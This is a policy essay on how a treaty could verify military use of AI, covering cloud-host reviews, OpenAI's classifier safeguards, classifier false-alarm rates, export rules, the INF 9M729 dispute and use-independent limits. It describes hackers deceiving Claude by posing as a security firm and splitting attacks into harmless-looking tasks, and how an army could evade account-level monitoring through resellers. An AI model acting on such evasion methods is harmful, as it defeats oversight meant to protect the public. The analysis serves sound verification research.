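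On 6 August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the story, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

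The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages between staff, and did not open the customer's files. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

The two reviews reached different results, though neither read the ministry's data. The second reviewers knew from the Guardian's story which unit and what kind of storage to look for. The company's records could confirm where the data was and that the ministry was paying for storage and AI, but the claim about what the storage was for came from people outside the company. An AI inspector with only a host's business records would be in the same position, and would need a tip like this to know which of thousands of accounts to examine.

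Microsoft acted about seven weeks after the story appeared. The unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the story, according to the Guardian's later report, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If one host cuts off a customer, the customer may move to another, which would start with no records of the earlier use.

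Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that the findings did not change after September. Among other improvements it lists, Microsoft now lets employees anonymously report worries about how customers use its technology, is strengthening its checks before signing national security contracts, and is looking at how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. Clearances matter because an employee cleared to work on a foreign military's systems may be legally barred from telling colleagues what happens there.

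### What OpenAI can check on a classified network

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War on 27 February 2026, the day the government broke with Anthropic. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI planned to keep running the safety software around its model. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

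The department can reach the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI will not install them on drones or other equipment in the field. OpenAI runs and updates classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by content. It says these will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the limits. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part. OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke the terms.

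This design lets the developer see what Anthropic could not, and it shows that a government will sometimes accept a company's checks on classified work. OpenAI gave no accuracy figures for its classifiers, so it is unclear how well the checks work. Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, though he was describing a rival on the day it took over his company's role.

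The contract's wording makes the classifiers' task harder. It bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for surveillance of Americans, but a request rarely shows its author's intention. It bars the department from using the system to direct autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control, so a classifier would need to know which rules apply to the weapon. OpenAI also argues that the cloud-only arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on board. That is probably true of a drone that must work without a signal, but a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle receive instructions from a model in a data centre.

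A more basic problem for a treaty is that OpenAI's classifiers look for particular abuses within military use, because the agreement allows the department to use the models for "all lawful purposes". The classifiers should therefore allow a lawful request for a list of targets. Inspectors would need classifiers that detect military use itself, and access to the results. OpenAI's cleared staff could not give those results to a foreign government without breaking American secrecy law, unless a treaty and a change in that law allowed it.

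### What outsiders know about Chinese military use

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at least had contracts with the defence ministries that used their products. An army can run an open-weight model on its own machines without a contract with the developer, and much of the public evidence about China concerns such models.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama to gather and process intelligence. They called the result ChatBIT and described it in a published paper. Meta's terms banned military use, but Meta had little power to enforce them because it had released the weights. The paper is good evidence that military researchers adapted an American model, but it contains no evidence that a unit ever used it in the field.

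Purchase notices are more direct evidence of actual use. In October 2025, Reuters reported seeing a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military units mentioned DeepSeek models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, but the unit may never have bought or used it.

Evidence from a hosted model is rarer. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to attack the computer systems of about 30 organisations. It believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Because Anthropic ran the service and could read the requests, it was able to find the hackers by investigating the pattern of activity across their accounts, which it then closed. Anthropic did not publicly identify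 the group as a military unit, so even a developer with the full record may find it easier to identify the state behind a customer than the specific office.

The Llama and DeepSeek stories relied on papers and tenders that Chinese authors and officials had published. An inspector could easily search the same sources, but a government that had signed a treaty against military use would have good reason to stop publishing such documents.

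### Sorting requests automatically

No company's staff could read every customer request, so the company would have to use classifiers. A classifier is usually a second AI model that reads a request, sometimes with the answer, and scores it. Its developers train it on examples of forbidden and innocent requests, then choose a threshold score for flagging requests. A lower threshold catches more forbidden requests but also flags more innocent ones.

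Some of the most detailed published accuracy figures come from Anthropic and cover classifiers that look for dangerous weapons knowledge. In early 2025 it tested one on 10,000 artificial prompts designed to trick Claude into helping, mostly with chemical weapons. The classifier cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and Claude refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Later that year, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration reported on a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. In a test on a few hundred artificial prompts, it caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms.

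The test produced no false alarms, but it was small. A classifier that flags none of 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 1%.

Both classifiers also had an easier task than distinguishing military from civilian use, as a treaty would require. Questions about building a nuclear weapon differ in content from questions about a power station, and the developers could write down the difference. But an army and a freight company may ask for a lorry route in exactly the same words.

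Existing filters also make mistakes about who is asking. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Other filters let too much through. In a test described by Just Security, the Law Reform Institute put plain questions to models from four leading American developers, without trying to trick them. Every model gave out information that US arms export rules would probably restrict, in at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build a way to check whether the answers were correct.

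### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a classifier as good at military use as the published ones are at weapons knowledge would produce mostly false alarms if military requests were rare. Suppose customers send a billion requests and 0.1% of them are military. The classifier detects 96% of the military requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- Of 1,000,000 military requests, it flags 960,000.
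- Of 999,000,000 civilian requests, it flags 9,990,000.
- In total it flags 10,950,000, and 960,000 ÷ 10,950,000 is about 9%.

More than nine in ten flags would therefore be for civilian users, such as hospitals and freight companies. At one minute per flag, one person would need 182,500 hours to read them all, or about a century of full-time work, and would spend most of it reading private civilian requests.

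Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. Even if the classifier caught every military request, still only about 9% of its flags would be correct. The table keeps detection at 96% and changes only the false alarm rate.

| Civilian requests wrongly flagged | Number of false alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990,000 | 9% |
| 0.38% | 3,796,200 | 20% |
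| 0.1% | 999,000 | 49% |

The figure of 0.1% for military requests is made up, and the true share would differ greatly between hosts. If a defence ministry rented a whole data hall, nearly every request there might be military and nearly every flag correct, but the inspector would already know this from the customer's name.

### Counting flags by account

A host could do better by counting flags per account. Suppose the billion requests come from a million accounts that send 1,000 each, and that 1,000 of those accounts belong to armed forces and send only military requests. A typical civilian account would collect about 10 flags by mistake, and a typical military account would collect about 960. The host could review only accounts with at least 30 flags. If the errors were independent, a civilian account would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 30, so reviewers would probably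 not examine any civilian accounts.

The method would still work if only one in 20 of the army's requests looked military. Each army account would then have about 57 flags, well above the threshold.

Real errors are not independent, however, because some civilian customers, such as military historians, defence journalists and companies that design war games, would set off the classifier day after day. If 0.5% of civilian accounts did so, the host would flag about 5,000 of them along with the 1,000 military ones, and only 17% of the flagged accounts would be military. Reviewers would still have far less to examine, with 6,000 accounts instead of nearly 11 million requests. They could also use evidence that a single request does not provide, such as the customer's name, its bills and whether its traffic rises during military exercises.

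Anthropic uses a similar second step. In 2025, news from the Middle East led many people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged some harmless conversations. A second program, which analyses flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them as harmless.

An army that knew about the method could hide among other customers. If it bought access from a reseller and sent one military request for every 999 civilian ones on the same account, the account would collect about 11 flags per 1,000 requests instead of 10, and nobody would notice. The host could ask the reseller for separate records of each customer, but it would depend on the reseller's honesty. Grouping also doesn't help the host find military requests that the classifier cannot recognise.

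### What export rules ask of cloud hosts

Governments already require some companies to find out who uses their technology and why. Of the rules now in force, these come closest to requiring cloud hosts to check for military use. However, each state applies them to protect its own security, and no treaty partner sees the results.

Until recently, a large gap in the American rules let Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips without a licence rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

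A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers supply to companies whose parent company is in one of these places. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. If a data centre takes on such customers later, it needs a licence then.

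The bureau gives military and intelligence work as a main reason for the rule, but the rule applies to customers based on where they are headquartered, whether or not they are military. A host can find the location of the headquarters in company registers. A Chinese bank above the limit therefore needs the same licence as a Chinese arms company. An army from a country outside the group doesn't need a licence under this part of the rule.

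The definition of "significant" leaves room for a good deal of military use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, at one data centre or across several that work as a single system. That is modest for training a leading model, but enough to run 58 copies of the one-terabyte model from earlier examples.

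One exemption does depend on use. Hosts need no licence to supply commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shops or posts for social media. To apply this exemption, a host has to know what its customer is using the chips for. If the customer runs its own software on rented machines, the host may have little evidence beyond the customer's word and the pattern of chip use.

An earlier rule, from January 2026, covers sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and deals more directly with armed forces. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a seller has to confirm that the chips will not go to restricted military users or uses, describe how the buyer will stop such users from accessing the chips remotely, and list the intended cloud customers in China and several other countries. Officials can compare the listed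 names with intelligence, but they do not get the customers' requests.

Checking what companies report is difficult because exports of software and data involve no cargo to inspect. SIPRI notes that authorities have to rely on special audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and that some companies do not realise they are exporters. The remote-access rule is too new to have a track record. Data centres that already served the affected companies have 90 days, ending in February 2027, to get a licence.

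Governments have been checking buyers of physical goods for longer. In an end-use check, officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it is a real business and that the goods are where it said they would be. The Commerce Department keeps an Unverified List of buyers it has been unable to check. In December 2022 it removed 25 Chinese organisations from the list after the Chinese government cooperated and officials completed their checks. At the same time it moved nine Russian organisations to a stricter list because Russia had prevented the visits.

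The results depended heavily on whether the buyer's government would let the officials in, which a treaty's inspection rights are meant to settle in advance. But even on successful visits, officials checked a site and the objects at it, much as INF inspectors did. An official who found 10,000 chips in the right hall would have completed an ordinary end-use check, even if an army in another city was using those chips remotely.

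## Ambiguous evidence and the treaty's end

A treaty party that distrusts its rival has to raise the matter and get an answer, whereas an export official can refuse a suspect buyer the next licence. The INF parties raised such matters in the Special Verification Commission, a joint body with no judge and no power to punish. The commission settled many practical questions while both governments wanted the treaty to work, but it could not resolve a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, and the treaty ended in 2019.

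### What the commission could do

Under Article XIII (Reagan Library, 1987), either party could call a meeting of the commission, and the other had to attend. The commission's job was to resolve compliance questions and agree on ways to make the treaty work better. Its first session ran in Geneva from 6 June to 15 July 1988. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American and Soviet representatives took turns in the chair and could set up expert working groups. They kept their discussions confidential but could publish what they agreed.

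Much of the commission's early work was technical. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which it produced in December 1989, covers how to recognise an SS-20 launcher at the factory that once made them. Inspectors could count the axles, because the SS-20's vehicle had six. If the hosts objected to inspection equipment and the team leader could not persuade them, the equipment stayed behind and both sides sent their written views to their governments.

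Some harder disputes also ended in compromise. On 25 December 1993, Russia sent a training model of a new intercontinental missile out of the Votkinsk plant and refused to let American inspectors use all their usual procedures. Schneider (2026) recounts in *The INF Treaty and New START* that the two governments eventually narrowed the inspectors' right to image a canister's contents to "selective imaging". Schneider, a harsh critic of Russia's record, objects that this amended the treaty without the US Senate's consent.

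The commission could act only if both sides agreed. It could not order an inspection, demand a document or declare a violation. A government could meet its obligations under Article XIII by coming to Geneva and denying everything.

### Two tests that each looked legal

The treaty did not cover cruise missiles for ships or aircraft, and engineers may want to test a naval missile on land, where it is cheaper and easier to collect data. Paragraph 11 of Article VII therefore exempted such tests under these conditions:

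- The missile was not one for use from the ground.
- It flew from a test site.
- Its launcher was fixed, served only for tests, and looked different from the launchers of ground-launched missiles.

The fullest public version of the American allegation is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement from November 2018. Coats said that Russia had probably begun developing the 9M729 in secret by the mid-2000s and had finished a full series of flight tests by 2015. In his account, Russia used two kinds of test:

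| Launcher | Distance flown | What the test looked like on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Well over 500 km | A permitted test of a missile for ships or aircraft |
| Mobile, on land | Less than 500 km | A permitted test of a short-range missile |

The allegation depended on whether both launchers fired the same missile. If they did, Russia had a ground-launched missile with a banned range. The short flights from the mobile launcher did not make the missile legal, because the treaty measured a cruise missile's range by how far it could fly before its fuel ran out.

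This helps explain why the United States took so long to accuse Russia. It knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile, but Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress that it learned only later in the tests that the missile was ground-launched. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Obama administration briefed Congress in late 2011, raised the issue with Russia in May 2013, told its NATO allies in January 2014 and went public that July. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that the two-part pattern of tests may partly explain why the United States had not released a "smoking gun" earlier.

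### Denial, display and withdrawal

Russia denied that it had tested any ground-launched cruise missile to a banned range, and complained that it had seen no evidence. The United States said it had supplied the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and Russia's designation for the launcher's chassis. But it did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Podvig and Woolf think the United States had convincing evidence that the fixed and mobile launchers had fired identical missiles. The United States showed evidence to some NATO allies, but never released the evidence that the missiles were identical to Russia or the public.

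Without it, outsiders had to guess. In February 2014 Schneider wrote that the missile was "almost certainly" the R-500, another Russian cruise missile. The State Department later ruled that out.

The United States called a meeting of the commission in November 2016. *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week* (Tabirian, 2016) describes it as the 30th session and the first since 2003, though the Congressional Research Service dates the previous one to 2000. The delegations made no progress, and Russia reportedly began deploying the missile the next month.

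At a second meeting, in December 2017, the Americans disclosed the missile's serial number and the date and place of a launch, according to the Carnegie Moscow Center. Russia answered that the tests were legal under Article VII, paragraph 11. It now acknowledged the 9M729 but said that the missile's longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres. Podvig and Woolf understand the Russian position to be that a different missile made the longer flight from the fixed launcher.

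An admission would have had serious consequences for Russia. The Carnegie Moscow Center points out that if Russia had tested the 9M729 from an Iskander-M launcher, which it used for permitted short-range missiles, the treaty's type rule would have required it to destroy every launcher of that type.

President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. That month, NATO's secretary general called a Russian violation only "the most plausible assessment". On 4 December, NATO's foreign ministers fully endorsed the American finding, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply.

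On 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats offered to display the missile if the Americans would demonstrate that their missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused. Russia held the display anyway on 23 January, showing the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. Russia said the 9M729 was slightly longer than the permitted 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length added no range.

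American and NATO officials did not attend. They called the event a publicity exercise, and the Americans argued that a canister on a stand could not show how far a missile would fly. The only remedy they would accept was for Russia to destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February, both countries suspended their obligations, and the treaty ended six months later.

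Better evidence might not have saved the treaty. Russian officials had complained for over a decade that other countries near Russia could have the missiles it banned while Russia could not. Trump gave China's absence from the treaty as another reason for leaving. Podvig and Woolf note that the Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation before discussing a solution, which Moscow was not prepared to do.

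### Russia's counter-charges

Russia accused the United States of three violations. It had raised the first two as early as 2000–2001, long before the dispute over the 9M729.

| American system | Russia's charge | American reply |
|---|---|---|
| Target missiles for missile defence tests | Some, such as the Hera, flew about 1,000 km, which is within the banned range | The treaty allowed research rockets built from older stages, and these had never carried a weapon |
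| Armed drones | They fitted the treaty's definition of a cruise missile | A drone returns and lands, while a cruise missile destroys itself |
| Aegis Ashore, the land-based missile defence system in Romania and Poland | Its Mk-41 launchers could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles | The land version lacked the necessary software, fire-control hardware and support equipment |

The launcher charge was the most serious. The Congressional Research Service agrees with the United States that the treaty's wording covered launchers of ground-launched missiles, not every launcher that might fire one. But it also notes that the treaty, unlike some other agreements, did not require permitted and banned launchers to be visibly different. Russia could not tell from outside whether software was missing, just as the United States could not tell the range of a missile in its canister.

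On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a land-based Mk-41 launcher in California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said the system it tested was different from Aegis Ashore. The test makes Russia's technical worry look reasonable, though it does not prove an earlier violation.

### Intermediate-range missiles since 2019

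Both countries have since deployed missiles that the treaty would have banned. In April 2024 the United States sent a Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines. Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro that November, and in August 2025 it dropped its declared moratorium on deploying such weapons. Two months later, Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and another Ukrainian official said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is correct, the missile's range is well over twice what Russia had admitted. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

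### Would inspectors have caught it?

Article XI allowed inspections for 13 years, until 31 May 2001. In RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, Darya Dolzikova argues that the lack of inspections after that date made the crisis worse. The treaty had no procedure for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice in response to a particular suspicion. Dolzikova thinks a visit within a year of the first American complaint in 2013 might have settled the matter quietly and made denial difficult for Moscow.

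Simply extending the old inspections would probably not have done this. By 1991 their only remaining purpose was to confirm that former missile sites were still closed, according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. They covered listed sites and left out former missile factories. Kapustin Yar, where Russia tested the new missile, had been a listed site because the Soviet Union destroyed SS-20s there. But even an inspector present during a test in 2008 might have seen only a fixed launcher and what looked like a legal naval test.

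The American objection to the January display would also have applied to a challenge inspection of the finished missile. If Russia had opened the missile, inspectors could have estimated its range from the fuel tank and the weight, but Russia could have prepared a missile with a smaller tank for the inspection.

Inspectors might have done better at determining whether the missile on the fixed launcher was the same as the one on the mobile launcher. Measurements like those of 1988 could have shown whether the two matched. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that when the accusations began, the two governments had no jointly collected data to resolve such doubts. The end of inspections therefore mattered mainly because it ended the joint collection of facts. Renewing the old inspections' visits to listed test ranges would not have been enough to replace it because, as Podvig and Woolf point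 out, the treaty's procedures were not designed to check the characteristics of new missiles.

An earlier dispute shows that a visit can be effective when the violation is visible. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outward. In the early 1980s the United States found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. Three members of Congress visited in 1987 and reported that its location and direction broke the rule, although it would have been poor at guiding missile defences. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it. He also wanted a new treaty on strategic weapons, which American officials had said would be hard to conclude while the radar stood.

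Governments can also choose not to dispute a possible violation. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24 missile, which was essentially an existing single-warhead missile fitted with several warheads. The strategic arms treaty of the time arguably prohibited this, but the United States chose not to pursue the issue. Experts from both sides agreed that Russia would mark the new missile's container with a red-painted box so that inspectors could distinguish it from the single-warhead version.

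### The same dispute over a model

Suppose a treaty allowed companies to fine-tune a model to interpret aerial photographs but banned armed forces from using one to choose targets. In Hall A, a contractor could fine-tune a model and test it on pictures of bridges and fuel depots, supposedly for an insurer. The defence ministry could then load the same weights in Hall B and test them only on photographs of floods. As with the 9M729, each activity would look legal on its own, and a state that suspected a violation would have to connect the two.

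Making the connection could be easier than it was with the missile. If auditors had recorded the fingerprints of the weights in both halls, a match would prove that the models were identical without exposing an intelligence source. But a little more fine-tuning in Hall B would break the match, and inspectors would then have to test whether the models were related. Even a perfect match would prove less than it would have for the 9M729, because the treaty banned a long-range missile on a mobile land launcher whatever Russia did with it, while the ministry might really be using its model to look at floods.

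The proof that a model was used for targeting would probably be a request sent to it or an insider's account. This would be harder to reveal without exposing the source than the date of a missile launch, which several kinds of sensor might have detected. If only four engineers could read a customer's records, even the date of one request might identify the engineer who passed it on.

The accused state would also have time to remove the evidence. The press reported the American summons to the commission in October 2016, and the delegations met in mid-November. With a similar delay, an army could close its account and move to another host. The first host might then delete the records under its ordinary privacy rules.

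### What a challenge would need

No treaty provides for a challenge inspection of an AI model. One that avoided the problems of the 9M729 case might work like this:

1. **Preserve the records.** The accusing state names a hall and a range of dates, and the host must immediately stop deleting the relevant records. Network taps would need to have recorded their fingerprints already, so that nobody could alter them unnoticed.
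2. **Ask a narrow question.** The accusing state might ask whether a particular account used the model to choose targets. It would not have to say why it suspected this.
3. **Allow visits to unlisted sites.** Otherwise a state could avoid a challenge by moving the work to a building it had never declared.
4. **Examine the records in a sealed enclosure.** Both states' computers would run an agreed program and release only the answer.
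5. **Set a deadline.** If the host refused access or had lost the records, the treaty would count that against it. The INF commission had no such rule, so Russia could keep denying the charge at no cost under the treaty.
6. **Send the result to technical experts first.** They would try to agree on the facts before ministers argued about blame.

Storage would not be a serious obstacle. The data centre in the earlier traffic example sends out four gigabytes of text an hour, or about 35 terabytes a year. Five years of answers, roughly the time between the first known 9M729 tests and the first American complaint, would take up about 175 terabytes. Privacy would be a bigger problem, because the host would also be keeping five years of a hospital's questions.

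A state could abuse the procedure too, by making false accusations to disrupt a rival's data centres or learn about them. A yearly quota, like the one for INF inspections, would limit this and force states to save their challenges for their strongest suspicions.

A right to challenge can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it, and the inspected country may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation. In the first 25 years, no government requested such an inspection, although several accused others of cheating.

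The parties would also have to agree in advance on how a state could return to compliance. Russia could have destroyed its 9M729 missiles in front of inspectors, but a ministry that deleted its model might still have a copy. The accusing state would therefore probably want closer audits of that ministry's computing for some time.

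## Rules that do not depend on knowing the use

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile whatever warhead it carried, so inspectors who found one did not have to ask what it was for. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that several Cold War treaties worked this way. Negotiators worried mostly about nuclear weapons, but they limited whole classes of missiles because a missile is easier to check than its warhead.

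An AI treaty could similarly limit something that inspectors can see and that matters to military use. The candidates are weapons, data centres, computing power and a few functions, such as launching nuclear missiles.

### What makes a limit possible

Lamberth and Scharre, two American defence analysts, studied past attempts at arms control and concluded that success depends on whether limits are desirable and feasible. Governments want to limit a weapon when it seems horrible or destabilising and has little military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but most governments have given up chemical weapons instead, because they are less useful.

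Feasibility depends on four conditions:

- **Clarity.** The parties must agree on exactly what the rule forbids.
- **Control.** A government must be able to keep its own forces within the rule. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, and the restraint that both sides had shown in bombing cities soon collapsed.
- **Verification.** Each party must be able to check the others.
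- **Number of countries.** The fewer that have to agree, the better.

The INF Treaty named the missiles it covered, governments could lock them up, inspectors could count them, and only two countries had to sign. Military AI does worse on all four points, and it is also very useful to armies.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 show how much it matters how many countries must agree. Halfway through the talks, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. But all 128 parties had to agree, and the talks on a mandate to negotiate a treaty collapsed after Russia objected, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

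### Limits on weapons and their links to models

Because developers keep making models more general, Hickey thinks states would do better to limit weapons than models. Companies could then go on using the models freely.

Lamberth and Scharre give the example of a government that fears swarms of small drones choosing their own targets. The government could not tell by looking at a drone whether it could do this. A treaty could instead ban all small armed drones, whatever software they ran, and inspectors would check size, weight and payload. Civilians would lose little, since farmers and film crews do not arm their drones, but armies would give up a very useful weapon, as the war in Ukraine has shown. The ban would also be easy to break, because a soldier can attach a grenade to a drone from a shop. And it would not affect a model in a data centre that chose targets for aircraft or artillery.

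A narrower rule would allow the drone but stop a model from firing its weapon. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, describes how inspectors could check this without reading all the drone's software:

1. Engineers divide the drone into subsystems, such as navigation, fuel and weapon release.
2. The owner keeps most of them closed, and inspectors assume that AI may control anything inside these "quarantine zones".
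3. The owner opens the weapon release to inspectors as a "verification zone".
4. Every command to the weapon release goes through a short piece of software called a checkpoint. The checkpoint could accept target coordinates from a navigation model, but it accepts an order to fire only from a human operator's controls.
5. Inspectors read the checkpoint's code, trace where its commands come from, and keep a fingerprint of the code to compare on later visits.

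Like the INF size rule, inspecting only part of a weapon would protect most of the owner's secrets. Mittelsteadt admits that few existing weapons can be separated cleanly into parts this way, and that opening one part to inspectors makes the weapon easier to hack.

Inspectors could also look for AI chips near the weapon. This would miss small drones that run AI on ordinary processors. It would also miss a drone that took its orders from a model in a data centre, since the drone would need only a radio. Mittelsteadt therefore also wants proof that no AI elsewhere can reach the weapon.

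For a cloud-hosted model, the main weakness is the radio link, because the checkpoint can confirm that an order to fire came from the operator's console but not whether an officer or a program gave it. Inspectors would have to examine the console as well. Even then, an officer who approved every target that a model proposed would be obeying the rule. The American use of Claude in the Maven system, where officials say that humans make the final decision, could also comply.

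Mittelsteadt takes a standard for verification from Paul Nitze, who led the early American negotiations on INF missiles. Nitze wanted to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. An army could commit such a violation overnight by sending new software to a thousand drones. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting each weapon with a device that regularly broadcasts the fingerprint of its code. But Lamberth and Scharre warn that this kind of monitoring could make an innocent improvement look like cheating if an army updated its software just before a conflict.

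### Separate military data centres

A treaty could also classify data centres instead of requests. Each party would list the data centres that its armed forces use and pledge that all the others were civilian. Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, as a precedent because it barred the parties from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites. An inspector who found such a missile at a launch site did not need to establish its purpose.

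Inspectors would hardly need to enter the military data centres, because everything inside would already count as military. They could estimate the number of chips from outside and compare it with an agreed limit. Most of their work would be at the civilian sites, where they would check contracts, bills and network connections for military customers.

The United States already keeps its classified computing on separate networks, so its most secret work would have to move the least. It is harder to decide whether the pledge should cover the rest of an army's computing. If it covered every military customer, inspectors would only have to identify the customer, not the use, but the army would also have to move its payroll and hospital bookings to military sites. If it covered only targeting and war planning, far less would have to move, but inspectors would again have to read requests to find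 out what they were for.

The broader pledge would be expensive. Suppose an army needs 1,000 chips on an ordinary day and 10,000 in a crisis. In a shared data centre, other customers can use the spare 9,000, but in a military one they would sit idle. Cloud hosts would lose defence business at their ordinary sites, and taxpayers would pay for the new military sites. An enemy could also use the list to choose targets, although the list might make attacks on civilian data centres harder to justify.

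An army could break the pledge by opening a civilian account through a contractor. Even a customer that doesn't hide its identity can be hard to check, as Microsoft found with the Israeli defence ministry.

The separation could also collapse in a crisis, because an army could copy its model into a civilian data centre in minutes.

### Limits on computing power, whatever the purpose

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. It requires approval for training runs above 10²² operations and bans those above 10²⁴. If a developer exceeded these limits without permission, the parties would assume it was trying to build superintelligence, whatever its real aim.

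The evidence would come mainly from chips. Each state would register its large clusters, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the 16 H100s allowed outside monitored sites would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the higher limit of 10²⁴. At the same rate, the 10,000 chips in Hall B of the imaginary data centre would reach the higher limit in about 28 hours. A monthly visit could easily miss a banned training run, so inspectors would need to monitor the hall continuously.

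This proposal would burden civilians the most. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep running those models but could not train new ones on that scale. The draft lets officials make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Exceptions would reduce the burden, but someone would again have to judge a model's purpose, for example whether a large medical model was really for medicine.

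Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If the trend continued, the computing needed would fall to a hundredth in a little over four years. A developer could then match today's 10²⁴-operation model (the higher limit) with 10²² operations (the lower limit). Sixteen unmonitored H100s could perform that many operations in a week. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms. Inspectors would have to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which are much less certain than counting chips.

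The limits would do little to stop armies from using AI. An army could keep running any existing model, and most fine-tuning would fall well below the threshold for approval. For example, the model that recognised military sites in aerial images had about two billion learned numbers. Training takes roughly six operations for each learned number and each token, so a model of that size could be trained on about 830 billion tokens before reaching 10²² operations, and fine-tuning normally uses a tiny fraction of that.

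Lamberth and Scharre also think controlling computing power works poorly once a developer has finished training a model. A limit on training can delay more capable models for everyone, including armies, but it cannot stop armies from using an existing model.

### Bans on a single function

A treaty could instead forbid one especially dangerous use of AI. The usual example is letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments find such uses easy to disavow but have made no formal commitment to renounce them.

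This ban would not burden civilians, since they don't launch missiles. But it would be very hard for a rival to check. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a rival probably could not see what part AI plays in nuclear command. Inspectors could in principle treat the launch controls as one of Mittelsteadt's verification zones, but few governments would show a rival how their nuclear launch system works.

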